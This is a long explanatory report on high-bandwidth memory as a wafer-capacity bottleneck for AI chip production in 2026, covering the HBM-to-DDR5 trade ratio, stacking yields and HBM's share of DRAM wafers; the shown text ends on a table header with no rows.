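# High-bandwidth memory as the second wafer shortage limiting AI chip production in 2026

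## What an AI chip is made of, and what was reported in March 2026

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's Rubin GPU or Google's TPU, is a chip package designed to train or run AI models. Its processor dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the model's numbers and supply them to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. The processor dies and the memory come from different kinds of factory and are wired together in a further step called advanced packaging.

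Very few companies can supply any of this. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, lists TSMC of Taiwan as the company that makes the processor silicon and joins the parts. It lists SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States as the makers of HBM. In March 2026, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis reported that factories worldwide could not make enough processor silicon or enough memory for the accelerators customers wanted to buy.

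### From wafers to a finished package

Both kinds of die begin on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that usually measures 300 mm across. Machines deposit, pattern and etch one layer of material after another until the disc holds a grid of identical circuits. This involves thousands of steps and can take more than three months, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an explainer from ASML, a Dutch company that makes patterning machines. A diamond saw then cuts the disc into rectangular chips, or dies. A wafer can hold from a few dozen to thousands of dies, depending on their size.

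A wafer holds a few dozen of Rubin's processor dies. NVIDIA builds the GPU from two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, which is around 800 mm² according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. Roughly 60 dies of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer, and some of them will be faulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the yield, the share of dies that pass testing, at 50 to 85 percent for advanced processes, with lower yields for larger dies because they are more likely to contain a defect. At 65 percent, 39 of the 60 would work, enough for 19 GPUs.

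A process node is one generation of manufacturing technology. The nanometre figures in node names are labels for successive generations, not measurements, according to the Hoover Institution. N3, the most important node in this report, is TSMC's family of 3-nanometre processes. A factory's wafer capacity is the number of wafers it can process in a given time, usually a month. TechNode, citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News, reported in 2026 that TSMC was nearing its year-end target of 180,000 wafers a month on its 3-nanometre processes.

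The memory starts out in a different factory as DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, with a transistor that controls access to it. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it constantly. Blocks and Files contrasts DRAM with static memory, which keeps data in logic gates and needs no refreshing but costs more. Processor dies carry some static memory, but designers use DRAM for the hundreds of gigabytes that a large model needs.

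Ordinary DRAM, the kind in servers and PCs, can't deliver data quickly enough for an AI chip. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, estimates that GPU computing power grew 60,000-fold over 20 years while DRAM bandwidth grew 100-fold. HBM narrows the gap mainly by moving data over many connections at once, so no single connection has to be especially fast. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections, and Samsung (2026) gives 2,048 for its successor, HBM4.

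To make a stack, the memory company thins its DRAM dies to about 30 to 50 micrometres and piles them on a base die, which handles the link to the processor. Metal columns called through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry signals up and down the stack through what SK Hynix describes as thousands of microscopic holes in each layer. Tiny solder bumps join each die to the next.

The base die is closer to a processor than to a memory chip, and the three makers get it in different ways. Samsung makes its HBM4 base die on its own 4-nanometre logic process. SK Hynix buys its base die from TSMC, which makes it on a 12-nanometre process according to DIGITIMES, or a 14-nanometre one according to other reports. Micron uses its own design based on DRAM technology, according to The Nation Thailand's *Samsung wins ‘world's first' battle in HBM4 race*. So TSMC makes part of SK Hynix's memory as well as the processor,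 though on a much older process than N3.

Each Rubin GPU has eight HBM sites, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*, and NVIDIA specifies 288 GB of HBM4 in stacks of 12 layers. Each stack therefore holds 36 GB, or 3 GB per DRAM die, and the GPU uses 96 DRAM dies and eight base dies alongside its two processor dies. NVIDIA also gives a peak bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second. With 2,048 data connections per stack, that is about 10.7 gigabits a second per connection, a third more than the 8 in the industry standard.

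The last step is to join the processor and memory stacks. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* counts over a thousand wires between the processor and one HBM3E stack, more than a circuit board or an ordinary package base can fit into the space. TSMC instead uses a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), named for the order of its steps. According to WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)*, TSMC bonds the dies side by side onto a silicon interposer, a thin slab containing only fine wiring and vias. It then thins the interposer wafer from below until the vias are exposed, adds solder bumps and cuts the wafer into modules. Each module goes onto an organic substrate, which connects it to the rest of the computer. A plain silicon interposer can reach about 2,700 mm², according to TSMC's *CoWoS®*, and for larger packages the company embeds small silicon bridges in a moulded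 interposer instead.

The order matters for supply. HBM has to be on hand before packaging begins, as Epoch AI points out, so a good processor die with no memory to go beside it just waits in inventory. Memory without a processor waits too. And if the joining fails, the parts already attached go to scrap. (That is fairly rare: Epoch AI puts the yield of the mature version of CoWoS at 95 to 99 percent.)

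| Part or task | Main companies |
| --- | --- |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia; AMD; Google, with Broadcom; Amazon, with partners such as Marvell and Alchip |
| Processor dies | TSMC |
| DRAM dies and HBM stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| HBM4 base dies | TSMC for SK Hynix; Samsung and Micron for themselves |
| Interposer and final joining | TSMC for the most part |

### Why a logic factory cannot quickly become a memory factory

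Chipmakers routinely convert production lines from one generation of logic chip to another. TechNode reports that TSMC is converting 5-nanometre lines to add 3-nanometre capacity. Converting a logic line to DRAM is far harder, even though both kinds of chip start with the same 300 mm wafer and need many of the same types of machine. Processor and memory makers therefore can't easily relieve each other's shortages.

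Most of the difficulty comes from the capacitors. Each capacitor has to be tall to hold enough charge and narrow to save space, and a 3 GB die needs about 24 billion of them. The manufacturer makes them by etching deep holes, which must all be straight and equally deep. *DRAM Scaling Requires New Materials Engineering Solutions*, published by Applied Materials, which sells the equipment, describes how the protective mask wears away during the etch and limits how deep the holes can go. A logic factory doesn't need this step and has no line of tools set up for it.

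The transistors also differ. DRAM makers want transistors that barely leak, even if they are slow. Processor makers want fast transistors, with many more layers of metal wiring above them than a DRAM die needs. Silicon Ranch's *How to Make DRAM* explains that manufacturers use only one simple type of transistor in the memory array, to fit in as many capacitors as possible, and put the more complicated logic circuits at the edges. After years of tuning for one product, a factory has the wrong mix of tools and the wrong recipes for making the other.

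DRAM can be built into a logic chip. IBM's z15 processor included it, using a 14-nanometre process from GlobalFoundries, and SemiAnalysis has described TSMC research into placing DRAM among a chip's wiring layers. But that research is about small caches on the processor itself and would not increase the supply of DRAM dies for HBM.

A purchase by Micron suggests how long a changeover takes. In January 2026, Micron signed a letter of intent to buy a chip plant at Tongluo, Taiwan, from Powerchip for $1.8 billion, as Bloomberg's *Micron to Buy Taiwan Chip Fabrication Site for $1.8 Billion* (2026) reported. Micron wanted the plant's cleanroom, the dust-free space that chipmaking tools need, which covered about 300,000 square feet and was built for 300 mm wafers. Micron still had to refit and equip it. Tom's Hardware's *Micron acquires PSMC fab site in Taiwan for $1.8 billion* gave the second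 half of 2027 as the start of meaningful wafer output, and Micron's own announcement, carried in Barchart's *Micron Completes Acquisition of PSMC's Tongluo P5 Site in Taiwan*, gave fiscal 2028 as the start of meaningful product shipments. Micron, an experienced DRAM maker, would therefore need a year and a half or more to get from the deal to meaningful wafer output, even with the building already standing.

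Adding capacity takes longer when a company must first build the plant. TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new plant takes two to three years, that expanding production takes another year or two, and that there are no shortcuts. Wei was talking about logic, but memory companies need cleanrooms too. Capacity for both logic and memory is therefore close to fixed for a year or two, and neither can make up for a shortage of the other.

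### The March 2026 reports

Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) described this situation in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, published by SemiAnalysis on 12 March. The large cloud companies had sharply raised their spending plans and, in the article's view, would have spent more if they could have got the chips. Earlier in the AI boom, the limits had been CoWoS packaging and power for data centres. The article says the limit was now silicon, and there was not enough factory capacity for either advanced logic or memory.

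On logic, Chiam and colleagues call TSMC's N3 wafer capacity "one of, if not the, biggest constraints" and expect TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years. All the main accelerator families were moving to N3 or already on it, smartphone and PC chips also used it, and TSMC lacked the cleanroom space to add much more capacity. Packaging was still tight but easing, partly because customers could send some of the work to outside firms such as ASE and Amkor, or use a rival method from Intel.

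The heading of the article's section on memory calls it the "next biggest constraint". According to the article, if smartphone makers gave up N3 wafers and TSMC used them for accelerators, customers would quickly need to find more HBM. The article says that memory was already scarce in March 2026 and that accelerator makers would soon have to compete for HBM. It does not say that HBM, rather than N3, was limiting the number of accelerators at the time.

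Chiam and colleagues write that, per bit, HBM uses "roughly three times more wafer capacity than commodity DRAM", a claim that people went on to repeat. They add that the gap could widen to nearly four times with the move to HBM4 in 2026, and further with HBM4E in 2027. "Three times more" is usually read as three times as much, though it could literally mean four times as much. On the usual reading, a wafer that would give 90 units of ordinary memory gives about 30 of HBM. People in the industry call this multiple the trade ratio.

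A day later, The Decoder's news article *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* brought SemiAnalysis's claim to a wider audience. The article's summary gives the ratio "per bit", but the body text omits those words and says only that HBM consumes roughly three times more wafer capacity than standard DRAM. A reader could easily take this to mean that HBM production as a whole uses three times as many wafers as all other DRAM production, which SemiAnalysis did not claim.

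The Decoder cites only SemiAnalysis and repeats its figures, so the two reports are one piece of evidence. The *SemiAnalysis Podcast 27 March 2026*, in which the firm discussed the silicon shortage again two weeks later, is not independent evidence either.

Much of the evidence in that one article comes from SemiAnalysis's own estimates. The article draws on some public material, such as company filings for TSMC's capital spending, but it credits most of its charts to three in-house models, one each for chip factories, accelerators and memory. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) had described the memory model in February. The model compares production and expansion at each factory with demand for each type of memory, then uses the comparison to forecast revenue, prices and margins. Work like this can be very good, and analysts have few alternatives because chip companies publish so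 little about individual products. But outsiders cannot check most of the numbers, and the figures for late 2026 and 2027 are forecasts.

Epoch AI checked one part of this by estimating TSMC's 3-nanometre output for each quarter of 2025 from the revenue TSMC reports for the node, divided by an assumed price of $20,000 a wafer. Its estimates were 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's, and Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price may account for some of the difference. That is decent agreement for two outside estimates of a number TSMC doesn't disclose. But the check covers processor wafers that TSMC had already shipped and doesn't test the threefold ratio for memory.

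## Why HBM needs about three times the wafer capacity

The threefold figure is older than SemiAnalysis's article. By March 2026 Micron had been quoting it to investors for two years, usually as a "trade ratio" of three to one between HBM and DDR5, the current standard type of memory for servers and PCs. To get the trade ratio, take the number of wafers a manufacturer needs to produce some quantity of bits as HBM, and divide it by the number it needs to produce the same quantity as DDR5 on the same process node. An equivalent form is easier to work with:

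trade ratio = usable DDR5 bits per wafer ÷ usable HBM bits per wafer

Micron executive Sumit Sadana said at an investor forum in August 2026 that making 100 bits of HBM3E reduces DDR supply by about 300 bits, according to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026). If SemiAnalysis's phrase "three times more" is based on Micron's figure, it means three times as much, not four times.

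The comparison holds the number of bits fixed, so it leaves out speed, which is the reason customers buy HBM. It also holds the process node fixed, so neither product gains an advantage from a newer process. Only bits in a working product count, so a good DRAM die inside a faulty stack is a loss. Because the ratio measures wafers rather than factory time, the extra steps that HBM wafers go through on additional tools raise it only if they take up die area or reduce yield.

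### Micron's figure and who else supports it

In September 2023, Micron chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra told investors that an HBM3E die was roughly twice the size of a DDR5 die of equal capacity, that HBM also needed a base die, and that its complicated packaging hurt yields (*Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*). In December 2023, he combined these factors and said that HBM used "more than two times the wafer supply" of DDR5 for the same number of bits (*Fiscal Q1 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*).

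On 20 March 2024, Micron raised its estimate from "more than two" a quarter earlier to about three. In Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024), Mehrotra said that HBM3E took "approximately three times the wafer supply" of DDR5 on the same node, across the industry. He called this the "trade ratio" and expected it to be higher for HBM4. Later in the call, he started to say three times and corrected himself to "nearly three times", according to Insider Monkey's transcript. Micron's remarks did not explain the increase. The company had begun volume production of HBM3E since the previous quarter's estimate, so it may have replaced an engineering estimate with a figure based on real yields, but this is a guess.

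Micron has since kept its figure for HBM3E at about three and given higher ones for later generations. In June 2025, Mehrotra told an analyst that the ratio for HBM4 was above three because the die was larger, and that the ratio for HBM4E would be higher still, moving towards four (MarketBeat, 2025). In December 2025, he again gave investors a 3-to-1 ratio that "only increases with future generations of HBM" (Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025). S&P Global (2026) summarised an update from Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of operations, as saying that HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity per bit. By August 2026, Sadana expected the ratio to reach nearly four to one by HBM4E.

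The most useful of these statements came from Raghu Sreeramaneni, an engineer who works on HBM design at Micron. On 23 August 2026 he told Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, that HBM needs roughly three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity. Asked whether newer parts were narrowing the gap, he said it was "definitely not getting better", according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). He said Micron could close the gap only by giving up performance, which it would not do. ServeTheHome's live account of the talk, *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), also records that his threefold figure refers to HBM3E. The figure is therefore compatible with Bhatia's "more than three", since Micron was shipping the newer HBM4 by then.

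Micron, which sells both HBM and DDR5, had a reason to want investors to believe in a large ratio. In December 2023 it told them that HBM production would "help improve the overall DRAM industry supply-demand balance", which in a weak market means helping prices recover. But a large ratio also means that HBM is expensive to make, and on the March 2024 call Mark Murphy, the finance chief, warned that HBM would weigh on Micron's cost reductions. Micron's claim that the ratio is common across the industry is weaker, because Micron knows its own yields but has no obvious way of knowing SK Hynix's or Samsung's in any detail.

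*The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (2026) also puts HBM at three times the wafer area of conventional DRAM. It was published by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and sells the analysis but does not make memory. The public summary does not show how the number was calculated, so the agreement could partly reflect Micron's figure circulating in the industry. In September 2026, Choi Jeong-dong, a senior vice-president at TechInsights, told a seminar at South Korea's National Assembly that HBM needs far more wafers because its dies are larger and because it requires stacking and testing (박, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다"*).

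A better check is to build the ratio up from its causes and see whether three is a believable total.

### From a DRAM wafer to a stack

An HBM wafer starts as a DRAM wafer, with the same kind of capacitors and transistors as DDR5. The additional work is mostly for the TSVs, the vertical metal connections between layers. SemiAnalysis lists the tools involved. Etching machines make the holes, and deposition and plating tools fill them with metal. Further plating adds solder bumps. A temporary bonder then fixes the wafer to a carrier, because grinding will make it too thin to handle by itself. After grinding, another etch exposes the buried ends of the TSVs, and the other side gets its own bumps. Optical tools inspect the bumps for defects or the wrong shape. Dies for the top of the stack need no TSVs and only one set of bumps, because nothing sits above them, and the manufacturer leaves them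 thicker to survive handling.

The next step is stacking the dies. The TSVs are about 40 micrometres apart, so the bonding machine must place each die to within a few micrometres, and sometimes less than one. Samsung and Micron put an insulating film between the layers and apply heat and pressure to each layer in turn. SK Hynix melts the solder joints in batches, then fills the gaps in a single moulding step. SemiAnalysis rates this method as more productive and better at carrying heat away. The pressure in Samsung and Micron's method holds thin dies flat but can damage the bumps.

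The trade ratio comes from larger dies and from dies lost in production. The extra processing itself has little effect on the ratio, but it matters a good deal to how fast companies can add HBM capacity, since they have to buy the TSV tools.

### Larger dies

According to SemiAnalysis, SK Hynix's DDR4, the generation before DDR5, stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and its HBM3 stores 0.16, so HBM3 needs 1.85 times the area per bit. At those densities, a die holding 24 gigabits (3 GB) would cover about 81 mm² as DDR4 and 150 mm² as HBM3. The ratio is close to Micron's "roughly twice", even though Micron's figure is for a different company's dies and a later generation.

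SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to the area TSVs take up. At Hot Chips, Sreeramaneni gave a broader explanation that started with banks. A bank is a section of the memory array that can work independently, with its own circuits for selecting a row and reading it out. A DDR5 die has 32 banks, an HBM3E die 128 and an HBM4 die 256. A 24-gigabit die holds 768 megabits per bank if it has 32 banks, but only 96 if it has 256. Each bank needs some supporting circuitry however few cells it contains, so with more banks, more of the die goes to circuitry that doesn't store data, even if the cells are no larger.

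HBM has so many banks because it gets its bandwidth by running them in parallel. Wide data paths have to cross the die from the banks to the TSVs, and Tom's Hardware lists these paths, power delivery and the TSVs themselves as the main uses of the extra area. In return for that area, an HBM3E die can supply 256 gigabytes a second, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 die.

HBM also needs separate through-silicon vias (TSVs) to deliver power. Power enters at the bottom of the stack, and the voltage falls on the way to the top, especially when the DRAM draws heavy current to refresh its cells. For HBM3E, SK Hynix placed power TSVs all around the die instead of in two groups. According to SemiAnalysis, this increased the number of TSVs almost sixfold and cut the voltage drop on one supply line by up to 75 percent. SK Hynix also recovered some area by shrinking the die's peripheral circuits in the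 same design, but every TSV still takes up silicon that could have held memory cells.

### Lost dies and lost stacks

All memory makers get lower yields on HBM than on ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis thinks the front end, where the whole wafer is processed before being cut into dies, is a larger problem than stacking. It explains that an HBM die has to run at the promised speed within strict limits on power and heat, while receiving its power through other dies. DRAM tolerates heat badly, and a die in the middle of a stack is heated by the dies above and below it. A die that would work well in a DDR5 module can fail under these conditions.

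Customers' speed requirements can further reduce the usable output from each wafer. Nvidia's Rubin needs about 10.7 gigabits a second from each HBM4 connection, so a stack that reaches only 9 meets the industry standard but is too slow for Rubin. Unless the memory company has another buyer for that stack, its bits don't count toward usable output.

Stacking adds a loss of a different kind, because one bad layer can ruin a stack of otherwise good dies. If each bond succeeds with probability *p*, and the stack needs *n* of them, the simplest estimate of the stacking yield is

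stacking yield = *p*ⁿ

A stack of 12 DRAM dies on a base die has 13 layers and 12 bonds. At 99 percent per bond, the yield is 0.99¹², or 88.6 percent. (SemiAnalysis prints 87 percent for this case, which looks like a small slip. Its 92 percent for eight bonds is right.) The result depends heavily on *p*:

| Success rate per bond | 8 bonds | 12 bonds | 16 bonds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
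| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

A hidden fault in a die does the same damage as a bad bond, so makers test dies before stacking them. If 1 percent of dies pass their tests but fail in the stack, and 1 percent of bonds also fail, the table's 98 percent row applies. The formula assumes that failures are independent, but SemiAnalysis warns that they are not. A slight tilt that is harmless after four layers can add up to a fault after twelve, so tall stacks have somewhat lower yields than the table implies.

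### An illustrative breakdown

Combining the measured densities with the 99 percent example gives 1.85 ÷ 0.886, or about 2.1. Other losses must contribute a further factor of about 1.4 to bring the total to three.

Part of that factor can come from the base die. If it covers about the same area as a DRAM die, a 12-high stack uses 13 dies' worth of silicon to deliver 12 dies' worth of memory, a factor of 1.08. This extra silicon counts for Micron, which makes base dies on its own wafers, but not for SK Hynix when it buys them from TSMC, because those use none of its DRAM capacity. Two otherwise identical products could therefore have trade ratios 8 percent apart.

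Larger dies are also more likely to contain defects. If 90 percent of DDR5 dies work and defects fall at random across the wafer, the yield for a die 1.85 times as large would be 0.9 to the power 1.85, or about 82 percent, which is worse by a factor of 1.09. This estimate is crude because DRAM makers repair many defects with spare rows and columns. Still, with a larger die, fewer dies fit on each wafer and a smaller share of them work.

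| Cause | Factor | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More area per bit (SK Hynix HBM3 against DDR4) | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Stacking losses (12 bonds at 99 percent) | 1.13 | 2.1 |
| Base die on the company's own wafers | 1.08 | 2.3 |
| More defects per die because of its size | 1.09 | 2.5 |
| Everything else needed to reach three | 1.21 | 3.0 |

"Everything else" covers damage during TSV and thinning work, dies that miss their power, heat or speed limits, and bond yields below 99 percent. A factor of 1.21 is modest for all these losses combined. If 90 percent of DDR5 dies pass, the last two rows of the table imply that about 68 percent of HBM dies do. *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%* (Chen, 2026) reported that the yield of Samsung's HBM4E had passed 70 percent in internal reliability tests. That is a different kind of yield, for a product not yet on sale, so it can't confirm the 68 percent,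 but it suggests that yields around this level are normal for HBM.

The table combines figures for different products. Its densities are for DDR4 and HBM3, whereas Micron's ratio compares DDR5 with HBM3E. SemiAnalysis names the process node of the DDR4 but not of the HBM3, so a difference in node could account for some of the 1.85. The 99 percent is an example SemiAnalysis chose for its arithmetic, and the 90 percent for DDR5 is an assumption. The breakdown therefore shows only that three is a reasonable total, and it would take much better evidence to tell 2.7 from 3.3. Dies nearly twice as large and moderately poor yields are enough to produce a ratio of about three, without a very large loss at any single step.

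### Why the ratio rises with HBM4 and HBM4E

HBM4 doubles the number of banks per die and the number of data connections per stack, and both changes take up area. In June 2025 Mehrotra gave the larger die as the reason, and in March 2024 he had also cited higher performance and more complicated packaging.

Taller stacks raise the wafer ratio only slightly if the yield per bond stays the same. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, going from 12 DRAM layers to 16 lowers the stacking yield from 88.6 to 85.1 percent. That raises the ratio by 4 percent, and spreading the base die over more memory offsets about half of the increase. At 98 percent per bond, the stacking penalty is 8 percent, still far too little to take the ratio from three to four. For that, usable HBM bits per wafer would have to fall by a quarter relative to DDR5, and most of the fall would have to come from larger dies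 or lower front-end yields. However, taller stacks can also lower the yield per bond. The whole stack has to fit within a standard height, which the industry relaxed from 720 to 775 micrometres, so adding layers requires thinner dies, which warp and break more easily.

Yields also improve as a company gains experience making a product. Bhatia said in June 2026 that Micron's HBM4 yields were ahead of expectations and that production was growing about twice as fast as it had for 12-high HBM3E. So the ratio for any one generation probably falls over time, but the next generation brings a larger die and new problems. A forecast for HBM4 can depend a lot on whether it covers the first few months of production or the third year.

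SemiAnalysis expects the ratio to approach four with HBM4, while Micron expects that only with HBM4E, which goes into volume production in 2027. Micron is describing its own products, which it should know better than SemiAnalysis does. But SemiAnalysis covers all three makers, and an average that included a company with poor yields could well be higher.

HBM output per wafer can rise even as the trade ratio gets worse. Micron makes HBM4 on its 1-beta node and plans to make HBM4E on the next one, 1-gamma, which fits 30 percent more bits into the same area, according to Micron's figures in Barchart. If a 1-beta wafer yields 100 units of DDR5 and HBM4's ratio is 3.4, the same wafer would yield about 29 units of HBM4. A 1-gamma wafer would yield 130 units of DDR5 or, at a ratio of 3.9, about 33 units of HBM4E. That is 13 percent more HBM per wafer, but the ratio is higher because DDR5 output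 grew by 30 percent.

Micron's slides at Hot Chips fit this pattern. ServeTheHome gives over 12,000 mm² of silicon for a typical GPU package with eight 12-high HBM4 stacks, most of it memory. That is very roughly 115 mm² for each of the 96 DRAM dies and eight base dies. At 24 gigabits per DRAM die, the density is about 0.2 gigabits per square millimetre, up from 0.16 for SK Hynix's HBM3. HBM has been getting denser, but more slowly than ordinary DRAM.

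### When HBM and DDR5 use different nodes

The definition assumes that both products are made on the same node, but often they aren't. Micron expected 1-gamma to supply most of its DRAM bits by the second half of 2026, while its HBM4 was still on 1-beta. Comparing a 1-beta wafer of HBM3E with a 1-gamma wafer of DDR5 gives a ratio of 3 × 1.3, or 3.9, even though the HBM is unchanged. An analyst who estimated the ratio from a company's total shipments could therefore get "nearly four" even if those shipments included no HBM4E.

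Samsung's nodes give an even wider range. Patel and colleagues estimate that its 1c process produces about 70 percent more bits per wafer than its 1a process, two generations older, if both have the same yield. If a 1a wafer of DDR5 produces 100 units, a 1c wafer of DDR5 produces 170. At a trade ratio of three, a 1c wafer of HBM produces 57 units. The ratio is therefore only 1.8 when HBM on 1c is compared with DDR5 on 1a, but 5.1 when HBM is on 1a and DDR5 is on 1c.

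| Comparison | Wafers per bit, relative to DDR5 |
| --- | --- |
| HBM on 1c, DDR5 on 1a | 1.8 |
| HBM3E and DDR5, die size only | about 2 |
| HBM3E and DDR5, same node, all losses | about 3 |
| HBM3E on 1-beta, DDR5 on 1-gamma | 3.9 |
| HBM4E and DDR5, same node (Micron's forecast) | nearly 4 |
| HBM on 1a, DDR5 on 1c | 5.1 |

The figure of 1.8 understates how much DDR5 output Samsung gives up to make HBM. If Samsung has a working 1c line, it could use it to make either 170 units of DDR5 or 57 of HBM, which is still a ratio of three to one, because upgrading from 1a to 1c raises the output of both products. New nodes also start with poor yields. If only 60 percent of dies on a new 1c line work, against 90 percent on a mature 1a line, 1c's 70 percent output advantage shrinks to 13 percent.

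The 3.9 figure is more defensible, at least over a few years, because a company that keeps a line on 1-beta to make HBM may be giving up the chance to convert it to 1-gamma and make DDR5. But 3.9 is still too high. As Micron told investors in December 2023, newer nodes need more processing steps per wafer, so the same fab handles fewer wafers after a conversion. The true figure in that situation is between three and 3.9.

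Published ratios range from "more than two" to nearly four, mostly because they compare different things. They cover different HBM generations and different stages of production. Some count only die area, while others include every loss up to the finished stack. The baseline may be DDR5 or "conventional DRAM", which can include older and less dense products. The same-node ratio is the right one for a manufacturer deciding what to run on an existing line next quarter, because it can't change the node by then. In 2026 that ratio was about three for HBM3E and somewhat more for HBM4.

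## How HBM takes wafers away from ordinary memory

HBM is made from DRAM wafers, so a memory company without cleanroom space for more wafers can make more HBM only by making less DRAM for servers, PCs and phones. At a trade ratio of three, each extra gigabyte of HBM displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, so total memory output falls.

### The arithmetic of a fixed stock of wafers

Suppose that the industry can process a fixed number of wafers, and count the bits they would yield as ordinary DRAM as 1. If a share *s* of the wafers goes to HBM at a trade ratio of *r*, the remaining wafers yield 1 − *s* as ordinary DRAM, and the HBM wafers yield *s*/*r*. Adding the two gives

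total bits = 1 − *s*(1 − 1/*r*)

TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (June 2026) estimates that HBM took about 18 percent of DRAM wafers at the end of 2025 and will take 22 percent at the end of 2026 and 30 percent at the end of 2027. The table applies the formula to those shares, with 100 representing the output if every wafer were used for ordinary memory.

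| HBM's share of wafers | Ordinary DRAM bits | HBM bits (*r* = 3) | Total bits (*r* = 3) | Total bits (*r* = 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 18% | 82 | 6 | 88 | 86.5 |
| 22% | 78 | 7.3 | 85.3 | 83.5 |
| 30% | 70 | 10 | 80 | 77.5 |

Some accounts put the 2026 share at 23 percent, which would make the totals about 85 and 83.

The trade ratio does not affect the column for ordinary DRAM, because buyers of ordinary memory lose whatever share of wafers goes to HBM. The ratio only determines how much HBM the industry gets in return. *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* (卜, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports a Samsung executive's forecast that HBM will go from about 20 percent of DRAM wafer capacity to nearly 30 percent in 2027. It argues that the squeeze on ordinary DRAM could be two or three times as large as that change, because HBM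 uses three times the wafer area. But the 20 and 30 percent are already shares of wafers, so this counts the ratio twice. With a fixed stock of wafers, ordinary DRAM's share would fall from 80 to 70 percent, cutting its output by 12.5 percent.

For a given quantity of HBM that customers want, the ratio does determine how many wafers HBM takes from ordinary DRAM.

### HBM's share of bits and of wafers

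Figures from SemiAnalysis allow a rough check on the ratio. Chiam and colleagues equate 27.7 billion gigabits (Gb) with about 7 percent of all DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80 percent of HBM demand. That implies HBM demand of about 35 billion Gb out of a total of about 396 billion, or 9 percent of bits. At three to one, the HBM needs as many wafers as 105 billion Gb of ordinary DRAM. The other 361 billion Gb is ordinary DRAM, so HBM's share of wafers is 105 ÷ (105 + 361), or between 22 and 23 percent. That is almost exactly TrendForce's figure for the end of 2026. At four to one, the share would be 28 percent.

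TrendForce also estimates HBM's share of bits, so its figures imply a trade ratio of their own. If HBM has a share *s* of wafers and *h* of bits, then

*r* = [*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)]

| End of year | HBM's share of wafers | HBM's share of bits | Implied ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

Rounding alone means the 2026 ratio could be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.1, so the table can't show whether the ratio is rising as Micron says. The ratios are slightly lower than Micron's, as expected when the baseline includes older products such as DDR4.

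This check is weaker support for the threefold ratio than it looks. Memory companies don't publish how many wafers they use for HBM, and TrendForce calculates revenue per HBM wafer from estimates of die size and yield. If it estimates wafer input the same way, its wafer share already contains an assumed trade ratio. The check does show that two research firms with separate models have compatible estimates, with HBM at about a tenth of the bits and slightly over a fifth of the wafers.

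An older estimate implies less than half as much HBM as SemiAnalysis's figures do. In December 2025, TrendForce relayed figures from Taiwan's Commercial Times that put 2026 DRAM capacity at 40 exabytes (320 billion Gb). AI would take the equivalent of nearly 20 percent of that, counting each gigabyte of HBM as four gigabytes of ordinary memory, which leaves room for at most 16 billion Gb of HBM.

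The share also differs between companies. 卜 cites industry estimates that Samsung starts about 180,000 HBM wafers a month in 2026. Burch (2026) puts Samsung's total capacity at about 680,000 wafers a month in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, an article from an investment firm's research arm. If both figures are right, Samsung uses about 26 percent of its wafers for HBM, somewhat more than the industry average.

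### Most of the new wafers went to HBM

The supply of DRAM wafers is growing slowly. *Memory's $200B Inflection*, by the technology consultancy Creative Strategies, puts growth in wafer starts at roughly 6 to 8 percent a year towards the end of 2026. At 7 percent, 100 wafers at the end of 2025 become 107 a year later. The number used for HBM rises from 18 to 23.5, and the number used for ordinary DRAM rises from 82 to 83.5. HBM therefore takes about four-fifths of the added wafers, which agrees with Chiam and colleagues' statement that it was absorbing most of the growth.

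On these figures, HBM kept the number of wafers for ordinary DRAM almost flat in 2026 but didn't reduce it. Makers could still produce more bits by moving to newer nodes. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) forecast that most of the year's growth in bits would come from such upgrades.

### What falling sales of phones and PCs would free

If high memory prices lead people to buy fewer phones and PCs, the DRAM that would have gone into them can be used elsewhere. Chiam and colleagues estimated how much DRAM would be freed by three different falls in consumer shipments in 2026. The last two columns below compare the freed memory with their figure for HBM demand, about 35 billion Gb, before and after conversion at three to one.

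| Fall in consumer shipments | Ordinary DRAM freed | Share of all DRAM demand | Relative to HBM demand | HBM demand it could cover |
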